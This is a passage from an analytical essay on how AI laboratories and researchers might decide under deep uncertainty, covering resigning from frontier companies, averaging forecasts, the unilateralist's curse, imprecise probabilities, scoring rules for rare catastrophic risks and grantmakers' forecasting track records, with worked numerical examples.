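People who work at these laboratories face a similar choice. In October 2026, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He argued that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it can conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. On this view, a careful researcher may speed up the race by solving problems that would otherwise delay a model's release.

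Bengio concedes that people inside AI companies have far more information and resources than the public, which is the main argument for staying. If careful employees leave, the company may replace them with people who worry less and build the same model at the same speed with weaker safeguards. Some safety-minded people have joined a laboratory to shape its models. Carlsmith (2025), for example, announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character.

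People can also leave without giving up safety work. Benton (2026) says in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that he was moving to METR. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, is also recruiting, so he has an interest in the answer, though that interest fits his stated views.

The effect of resigning from an AI company may depend on how many others resign. One resignation might only remove a careful person from meetings, while a hundred at once might force the company to slow down. Forecasters could then predict harm in the first case and benefit in the second, and averaging those forecasts would not estimate the effect of either.

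### What an average can hide

In the invented example of the delay, suppose four of a laboratory's five advisers have never thought about rivals and expect the delay to lower the risk by 1 point. The fifth has thought about rivals and correctly expects the delay to raise the risk by 0.8 points. The mean of their forecasts is a fall of 0.64 points. The error identity still holds, since the mean's squared error is 2.07, compared with an average of 2.59 for the individual advisers. But the laboratory would delay when it shouldn't, whether it followed the mean or a majority vote.

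The fifth adviser's argument could correct the others' error completely, but averaging uses only that adviser's estimate. The laboratory should therefore have its advisers explain their reasons to one another before it combines their estimates. The XPT showed that this may not be enough, but it should work best when the others hadn't thought of the argument.

A mean near zero is also ambiguous. If two-thirds of the laboratory's advisers expect the delay to lower risk by 1 point and the other third expect it to raise risk by 2 points, their mean is zero, as it would be if every adviser thought the delay too short to matter. If all the advisers are right that the delay is irrelevant, the laboratory would gain nothing by investigating further. But if they are divided and it trusts them equally, finding out who is right would let it delay only if that would lower risk, which would reduce the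 expected risk by two-thirds of a point.

### Reasons to distrust a lone argument

Someone who has found one crucial consideration should expect that there may be more. Suppose that, after each reversal, there is a chance *r* that another one remains to be found. The chance of exactly *k* further reversals is *r*ᵏ(1 − *r*), and the present conclusion is right if *k* is even. Adding up the even cases gives:

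(1 − *r*)(1 + *r*² + *r*⁴ + …) = 1/(1 + *r*)

If *r* is 50%, the present conclusion is right 67% of the time. If *r* is 90%, it is right 53% of the time. If a wrong conclusion does as much harm as a right one does good, the expected benefit is a third of what it appears to be in the first case and about a twentieth in the second. This somewhat supports Karnofsky's case for limiting the weight of uncertain arguments, although in this model following the argument is still slightly better than ignoring it.

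Other people can help by finding a missing premise. If each of four colleagues has an independent 30% chance of spotting it, there is a 76% chance that at least one will. For this purpose, asking them for objections is more useful than asking for a numerical estimate.

Deciding as a group also protects against individuals who are too optimistic. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe how the most optimistic member of a group decides for everyone when any member can act alone. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon spread.

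Suppose five actors are considering a harmful act and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it good. If their errors are independent and any of them can act alone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The table compares this with the chance under other rules. Its last column covers a beneficial act that each actor has a 10% chance of wrongly judging harmful.

| Who must approve | Harmful act goes ahead, independent errors | Harmful act goes ahead, fully shared errors | Good act is blocked, independent errors |
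|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | 10% | 0.001% |
| A majority | 0.9% | 10% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 10% | 41% |

Majority rule prevents most harmful acts when the actors' errors are independent, but makes no difference when their errors are fully shared. Suppose each of five actors has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful act for a beneficial one, and there is a 50% chance that they all make the same judgment and a 50% chance that they judge independently. The harmful act then goes ahead 25% of the time if any actor can act alone, and 5.4% of the time under majority rule. Nearly all of that 5.4% comes from shared errors. AI laboratories study much the same evidence and face the same commercial pressures, so their judgments are probably far from independent.

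The curse is a reason to worry about who trains a dangerous model, because one laboratory can train one alone. A slowdown of the whole field is closer to the bottom row, because one laboratory that wrongly refuses to join can undo it. Anthropic's delay binds only Anthropic, so a more optimistic rival can still go ahead. Amodei's proposal that governments should be able to block the training of unacceptably risky models could stop that rival, if officials don't share its mistake.

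Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position defer to the group to some degree, for example by deciding together or by asking why nobody else has acted. They acknowledge that much historical progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries would have voted against them. To others, a sound argument that only one person has noticed looks the same as a mistake, so a rule that blocks such mistakes will sometimes block sound arguments too.

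### Cluelessness

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two situations in which people can't foresee an action's consequences. In the first, which she calls simple cluelessness, people have no reason to expect the unforeseen effects to be good rather than bad, so Greaves thinks they can reasonably ignore them. For example, helping someone across a road slightly changes when other people travel and whom they meet, and so may eventually change which children are born.

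Complex cluelessness arises when there are specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves discusses charities that save lives in poor countries, which may also change the size of the population and, as a result, much else. The considerations about Anthropic's delay seem to create the same problem. Nobody can dismiss them as random effects that cancel out, because each is a plausible way the delay could change the risk.

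One response is to use imprecise probabilities, which are ranges of values instead of single numbers. If a laboratory thinks the evidence supports any chance of losing its lead from 20% to 50%, the expected effect of a delay in the invented example ranges from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 0.5 points. The midpoint, 35%, gives a rise of 0.05 points, which makes the delay look almost neutral and implies more knowledge than the laboratory has.

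The range also differs from a tie, which any small extra benefit would break. If the delay also brought a guaranteed benefit worth 0.1 points, the range would run from a fall of 0.5 points to a rise of 0.4, and the laboratory still couldn't say whether to delay.

But the laboratory must still choose, since starting training on schedule is also a choice. The philosopher Adam Elga raised a related objection to imprecise probabilities in 2010. Suppose someone puts the chance of an event between 10% and 80%. One bet loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't, and another does the reverse. Each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other, so the person might decline both, although accepting both would guarantee a $5 gain. Defenders of imprecise probabilities can answer that someone who knows both bets are coming should plan to take them together, but a laboratory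 rarely knows what its next choice will be.

A laboratory that has only a range of probabilities can still choose by using a decision rule. If it is cautious, it might pick the option whose worst expected result is least bad. Here that means going ahead, because the delay could raise the risk by 0.5 points. But if the top of the range were 30% instead of 50%, the delay would be better at every value in the range. The laboratory would therefore have to argue about the ends of the range instead of the right probability, and no track record can settle either question. Stating the range is still useful because it shows that the evidence alone doesn't determine the choice.

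### Waiting, testing and stepping back

When a laboratory can't tell whether an action would help, finding out may be worth more than refining its estimate. In the invented example, a 35% chance of losing the lead makes going ahead slightly better. If further advice lowered the figure to 34%, the decision wouldn't change. But suppose the laboratory could get an answer to whether it would lose its lead, and that such answers are right 80% of the time. It would delay only when told that its lead was safe:

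0.65 × 0.8 × (−1) + 0.35 × 0.2 × 2 = −0.38

The answer would lower the expected risk by 0.38 points. A perfectly reliable answer would lower it by 0.65.

OpenAI's September delay could provide some information of this kind. Anthropic could check whether other laboratories pulled ahead during the delay or tightened their security in response. The delay is only one case, and the incident that caused it may also have influenced rivals. Waiting for such information is worthwhile only if it arrives before the decision matters and the wait does little harm.

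Anthropic can learn from the delay itself while giving up fairly little, because it can resume training and has set a date to review its progress. It could decide in advance what would make it stop or continue, such as a security test or a rival's release. By contrast, it can't recover a model's weights after someone has copied them. A step that might do more harm than good is easier to justify if people can reverse it, because they can stop if it seems to be doing harm.

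A short delay may reveal little about a long one. Rivals that ignore a six-week delay might take full advantage of a two-year one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and Anthropic's 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85. If he is right that the only safe choice is to stop, observing the effects of a short delay won't help much. Lifland likewise thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China.

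Resigning is harder to reverse, since a former employee may not get the job or its influence back. Researchers who think leaving would help only if many others also left could sign a pledge to resign that takes effect once enough people have signed. They would learn how much support there was before giving up their jobs.

Governments can also prepare to slow AI development without committing to a slowdown. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that society may need the option to buy time and that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown. People who disagree about whether to slow down now could all support this, since a government could leave the tools unused if slowing down looked harmful. Preparing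 could still do more harm than good, and in a comment published with the statement, Shengjia Zhao warns that a bad implementation could make things worse.

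## Rare and irreversible outcomes, and choosing a method for many decisions

A laboratory decides only once whether to delay a particular model, but it can use the same method to decide about hiring, security, releases and later delays. Someone who thinks the forecasting evidence applies to AI strategy can therefore argue that only the method needs a track record, and that the laboratory can build one from decisions that have little else in common.

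### The record of a method

*Noise*, by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, is about unwanted variation between people's judgments. It describes a singular decision as "a recurrent decision that happens only once" (quoted in LSE's *Book Review*, 2022). It holds that this variation affects one-off decisions as well as repeated ones, so a remedy such as averaging should help with both.

Averaging has a good record across different kinds of questions. The million contracts in *The knowability of the future* covered twelve subject areas on Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. Each contract settled only once, but the probabilities were well calibrated overall, as Tabarrok (2026) emphasizes in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*. So a method can evidently do well over a long series of one-off events.

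However, the markets' record varied by subject. Blizovsky (2026), in the Hebrew article *Tel Aviv University study*, reports that they overestimated probabilities in military conflicts, international relations and technology, and underestimated them in elections. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that calibration on Kalshi and Polymarket also depended on the time left before a question resolved and the size of the trades. It also found that political prices were often too close to 50%.

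A laboratory that relies on a method's overall record therefore faces the reference class problem again. Correcting for the markets' bias on technology would mean lowering forecasts, but most forecasters of AI abilities have underestimated them.

### Whether other methods have a better record

A laboratory that rejects averaging must decide in some other way, perhaps by following one detailed model of how competition between AI companies will go. Nobody has shown that following a single model works better than averaging for one-off strategic choices. Critics who demand proof that averaging works for such choices should therefore demand the same proof for their own method.

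This is a fair reply to anyone who treats a favourite model as the default. But a lack of evidence for one method isn't evidence for the other. Suppose, as an invented example, that when the two methods disagree in areas researchers have tested, averaging gives the better decision 70% of the time. Suppose also that there is a one-in-four chance that this record carries over to AI strategy, and that otherwise the two methods are equally good. The chance that averaging gives the better decision is then:

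0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 50% = 55%

That is enough reason to choose averaging if the laboratory must use one of the two, but it doesn't justify much confidence in the decision. If averaging would be right only 40% of the time when the record doesn't carry over, perhaps because most advisers share an outdated view of AI, its overall chance of being right falls to 47.5% and the laboratory should follow the single model.

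The comparative argument therefore supports averaging as a default for people who think it would do about as well as the alternative in areas researchers haven't tested. Someone with a specific reason to think most advisers are wrong can reject that premise, but should expect others to ask for the reason.

### Predicting an event and being exposed to it

A method's record usually counts every decision equally, but a few decisions may matter more than all the others combined. The essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb has long argued that this makes forecasting scores a poor guide to decisions. *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013) distinguishes "binary" predictions, which are only about whether something happens, from "vanilla" exposures, where the gain or loss depends on the event's size. Most real decisions involve exposures.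 Rare, extreme events and errors in a model can greatly change the value of an exposure while hardly affecting a binary prediction.

Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) illustrates this with a trader who predicts that the market will go up but has bet on it going down, which his manager thinks is a contradiction. Both the prediction and the bet make sense if the market has a 90% chance of rising by 1% and a 10% chance of falling by 20%, because a rise is likely but the expected change is a fall of 1.1%. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019), Taleb complains that economists and decision scientists often treat forecasts and payoffs as interchangeable.

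Suppose that two AI models each have a 5% chance of causing an accident that costs more than $1 billion. With the first model, every such accident would cost $2 billion. With the second, 98% would cost $2 billion and 2% would cost $1 trillion. A forecaster who says 5% for both is exactly right and gets the same expected Brier score on each. But the expected loss is $0.1 billion for the first model and about $1.1 billion for the second.

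Averaging more forecasts of whether an accident will happen can't reveal this difference, and past accidents may not either. If models of the second kind had already caused 30 accidents, there would be a 55% chance that none was among the very damaging ones. A laboratory has to ask its advisers how bad an accident could be as well as how likely it is.

### The dispute between Taleb and Tetlock

In 2022, Taleb and his co-authors called superforecasting research a "masquerade" that used sports-like tournaments to assess extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that the research had never aimed to assess such risks. IARPA wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, and it chose questions about events that experts thought had a 10–90% chance of happening.

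In their reply, Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to "fall toward zero" for increasingly rare events. They add that nobody knows how rare an event must be before the benefit disappears, and that nobody had yet tested superforecasters on extreme risks. Superforecasters have since made forecasts about such risks in the XPT, but nobody can score their answers yet.

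Their main counterargument is that precaution also depends on probabilities. Taleb's group limits its call for extreme caution to risks that can multiply and spread through a whole system, and accepts that some claims of risk are frivolous. Someone therefore has to judge which claims are plausible. Otherwise, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto genetically modified crops or a particle accelerator. AI requires the same judgment, since people disagree about whether a given model could cause that kind of harm.

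Tetlock and colleagues illustrate the value of accuracy by comparing hypothetical groups of superforecasters and ordinary forecasters, loosely based on tournament results. A decision-maker who wants to catch 50% of real dangers must accept false alarms in 16% of harmless cases with superforecasters and 31% with ordinary forecasters. The advantage shrinks if the decision-maker wants to catch 99% of dangers, because the false alarm rates rise to 90% and 96%. So if missing a danger would be disastrous, better forecasters may barely reduce unnecessary precautions, at least at the skill levels in this example.

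Better forecasts can still help when a risk rises well above its usual level. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent US president would have done in autumn 2019 after learning that the chance of a pandemic in 2020 was 10% rather than 1%. Similarly, a laboratory could check its safeguards when its advisers' risk estimates rise sharply, even if it doubts the exact figures.

### What scores show about small probabilities

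Suppose an event's true probability is *p* and a forecaster says *q*. The event happens with probability *p*, giving a Brier score of (1 − *q*)², and otherwise the score is *q*². The expected score is:

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term on the right comes from chance and is the same for everyone, so only the second depends on the forecast. The statistician David Aldous starts from similar algebra and uses simulations to study how well tournaments identify the best forecasters.

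The Brier score penalizes an eightfold underestimate of a catastrophe's probability no more than a small error on an even-odds question. For extinction from AI by 2100, the XPT's median forecasts were 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. If the true probability of an event is 3%, a forecast of 3% has an expected Brier score of 0.0291. A forecast of 0.38% scores 0.0298, which is worse by only 0.0007. Forecasting 47.4% when the true probability is 50% worsens the expected score by the same amount.

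The logarithmic score is more sensitive to errors of this kind, and Tetlock and colleagues suggest it for rare events. It penalizes a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The expected difference between the two forecasters is then:

0.03 × ln(0.03/0.0038) + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.9962) = 0.036

These differences add up across independent questions. Their total is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results are under one forecast than under the other. A ratio of 20, a fairly demanding standard of evidence, requires a total of ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 83 comparable questions on average.

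Even 83 questions may not be enough. If the true rate is 3%, two or three events would be typical, but the ratio passes 20 only if at least three occur, which has a 46% chance. There is an 8% chance that none occurs, in which case the results favour the wrong forecaster by about 9 to 1. If the true rate were 0.38% instead, about 160 questions would be needed for the ratio to reach 20 on average.

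The extinction question will never provide useful evidence of this kind. If humanity survives to 2100, that will favour the superforecasters' figure over the experts' by a ratio of only 1.03. Extinction would favour the experts' figure by a ratio of 7.9, but nobody would be alive to use that evidence. Researchers could use other rare events instead, but they would need dozens of independent ones on which the two groups disagree about as much, and for similar reasons.

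### When one error ends the series

A good average record can also mislead when an error can't be undone. Suppose a method gives the right decision 90% of the time and any error is fatal to the laboratory. If errors are independent, the laboratory's chance of surviving ten decisions is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Suppose 1,000 laboratories use this method and each right decision makes a laboratory 20% more valuable. After ten decisions, about 651 of the laboratories no longer exist, and the other 349 are each worth about six times as much as before. Counting the failures as zero, the average value of the 1,000 laboratories has risen by a factor of 2.2. An investor with shares in all of them might reasonably like the method, but someone whose future depends on a single laboratory can't rely on that average. The 349 survivors all have perfect records, so anyone who studied only them would conclude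 that the method never fails.

A less accurate method can be safer. If it errs in 30% of decisions but makes a fatal error in only 1%, the chance of surviving ten decisions is about 90%. For choices that could end in disaster, a laboratory should therefore compare methods by how often they lead to fatal errors, because counting all errors equally would favour the more accurate method even though it is more dangerous.

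But that is hard to measure. To be 95% confident that a method's fatal error rate is below 1%, someone would need to see it used about 300 times without a fatal error. Others can learn from an error that destroys one company, but nobody would be left to learn from an error that destroys everyone. According to Tetlock and colleagues, critics of forecasting research argue that it may take centuries to find out who is well calibrated about extreme risks, and that even then the evidence would come from a single run of history. For example, nobody will ever know how lucky the world has been to avoid a third world war. Tetlock and colleagues answer that people should still try to improve these judgments because policy depends on them.

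This problem also applies to someone who follows one detailed argument about AI risk, since they have no record of avoided catastrophes either. It still weakens the case for choosing a method by its record, because the available records are about errors people survived.

### Decisions that depend on the same assumption

The calculation so far treats errors as independent. Suppose instead that all ten decisions depend on one assumption, such as that the laboratory's tests would reveal a dangerous model, and that this assumption has a 90% chance of being true. All ten decisions are then right if the assumption is true and wrong if it is false.

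| Result of ten decisions | Independent errors | One shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 35% | 90% |
| Four or more errors | 1.3% | 10% |

If any single error is fatal, the laboratory is much more likely to survive when its decisions share an assumption. If it could recover from three errors but not from four, sharing an assumption makes disaster about eight times as likely. Spreading decisions across different assumptions is therefore a good policy when errors are recoverable, but it can be a bad one when each decision could be fatal.

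The argument from methods to decisions is also weaker when the decisions share an assumption. Using a method many times evens out good and bad luck only if its errors are at least partly independent. Ten releases that depend on the same assumption about testing are more like one large bet than ten small ones. If the tests work on today's models but would miss dangerous behaviour in more capable ones, nine safe releases could make the laboratory more confident just before the tenth goes wrong.

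### The forecasting records of grantmakers

Most decisions at an AI laboratory are much smaller than this, and many are reversible. A laboratory can drop a safety procedure that doesn't work or move staff back to their old projects. Results from such decisions do accumulate, and a laboratory can record its own forecasts and learn from how they turn out.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, started doing this in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. Staff investigating a possible grant can write down probabilities for events such as the grantee hiring a certain number of people within a year. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) reports that staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022. They had judged 743 of the 1,345 that were ready to score as true or false.

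Open Philanthropy's staff had an average Brier score of 0.217, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. Untrained volunteers in the Good Judgment Project's first year scored about 0.21 on the same scale. The staff were fairly well calibrated but not very good at telling which events would happen, scoring 0.037 on a measure of that ability that ran from 0 to 0.25 here. Prieto notes that staff made most predictions in seconds or minutes, and isn't sure that spending longer would be worthwhile.

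The results at the ends of the scale matter most for rare events. Predictions with a probability of 10% or less averaged 6%, but 12% of them came true. Those above 90% came true only slightly more than half the time, though there were only eight. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) found a similar pattern in 198 resolved forecasts. Events its researchers had given a 10–20% chance, averaging 17%, happened 25% of the time. Both organizations therefore seem to have underestimated how often unlikely things happen, but neither record shows whether they could tell a 3% risk from a 0.38% one.

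These records have other weaknesses. At Open Philanthropy, the person who made a prediction usually also scored it, and many overdue predictions hadn't been scored. Only 13% of its predictions were about outcomes four or more years away. Some of GiveWell's forecasts were about its own future estimates, which its researchers hadn't finished when the forecasts were due to be scored.

More importantly, most of these forecasts were about milestones. A grantee can hire staff on time and still achieve nothing useful, so an accurate forecast doesn't show that the grant was a good decision. GiveWell has begun to check its decisions more directly by comparing what some past grants achieved with what it had expected. Its *Looking Back to Give Better* describes four cases from 2026 or earlier.

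| Grant | Result |
|---|---|
| Cash incentives for childhood vaccination in Nigeria ($17 million) | About twice as cost-effective as expected |
| Chlorine dispensers for drinking water (about $65 million) | About a third as many users as expected |
| Mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo | About as cost-effective as expected |
| Advice to Tanzania's government on treating pneumonia ($13 million) | Unclear |

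Feedback can help even when it is misleading at first, as it was with the dispensers. The charity's routine monitoring had greatly overstated their use, and the error was found only after a separate study in Kenya and independent surveys in Uganda and Malawi. GiveWell then decided not to renew the funding. It could correct its mistake because the grant was due to end and people could count the users.

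Advice to governments was much harder to judge. The share of Tanzanian health facilities that stocked the recommended drug rose from about 48% to 90%, but the government had already been working toward this, so GiveWell couldn't be sure how much the advice had helped. Many efforts to influence AI policy have the same problem, because an organization could fund them for years and learn whether the policy passed but not how much its funding had helped.

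None of these records tests averaging against single-model reasoning. GiveWell's comes closest, because Karnofsky devised cluster thinking to explain its choices, but GiveWell hasn't published what a sequence thinker would have recommended for the same grants. A laboratory could fill this gap for its smaller decisions by writing down in advance what each method recommends and later checking which was right when they disagreed. If averaging were right in 70% of disagreements, it would take about 36 disagreements, on average, to reach a likelihood ratio of 20 against the view that the methods are equally good. If the methods disagreed on a quarter of decisions, the laboratory would need to record about 145 decisions. GiveWell made 660 forecasts in three years, so an organization that makes many small decisions could plausibly record that many.
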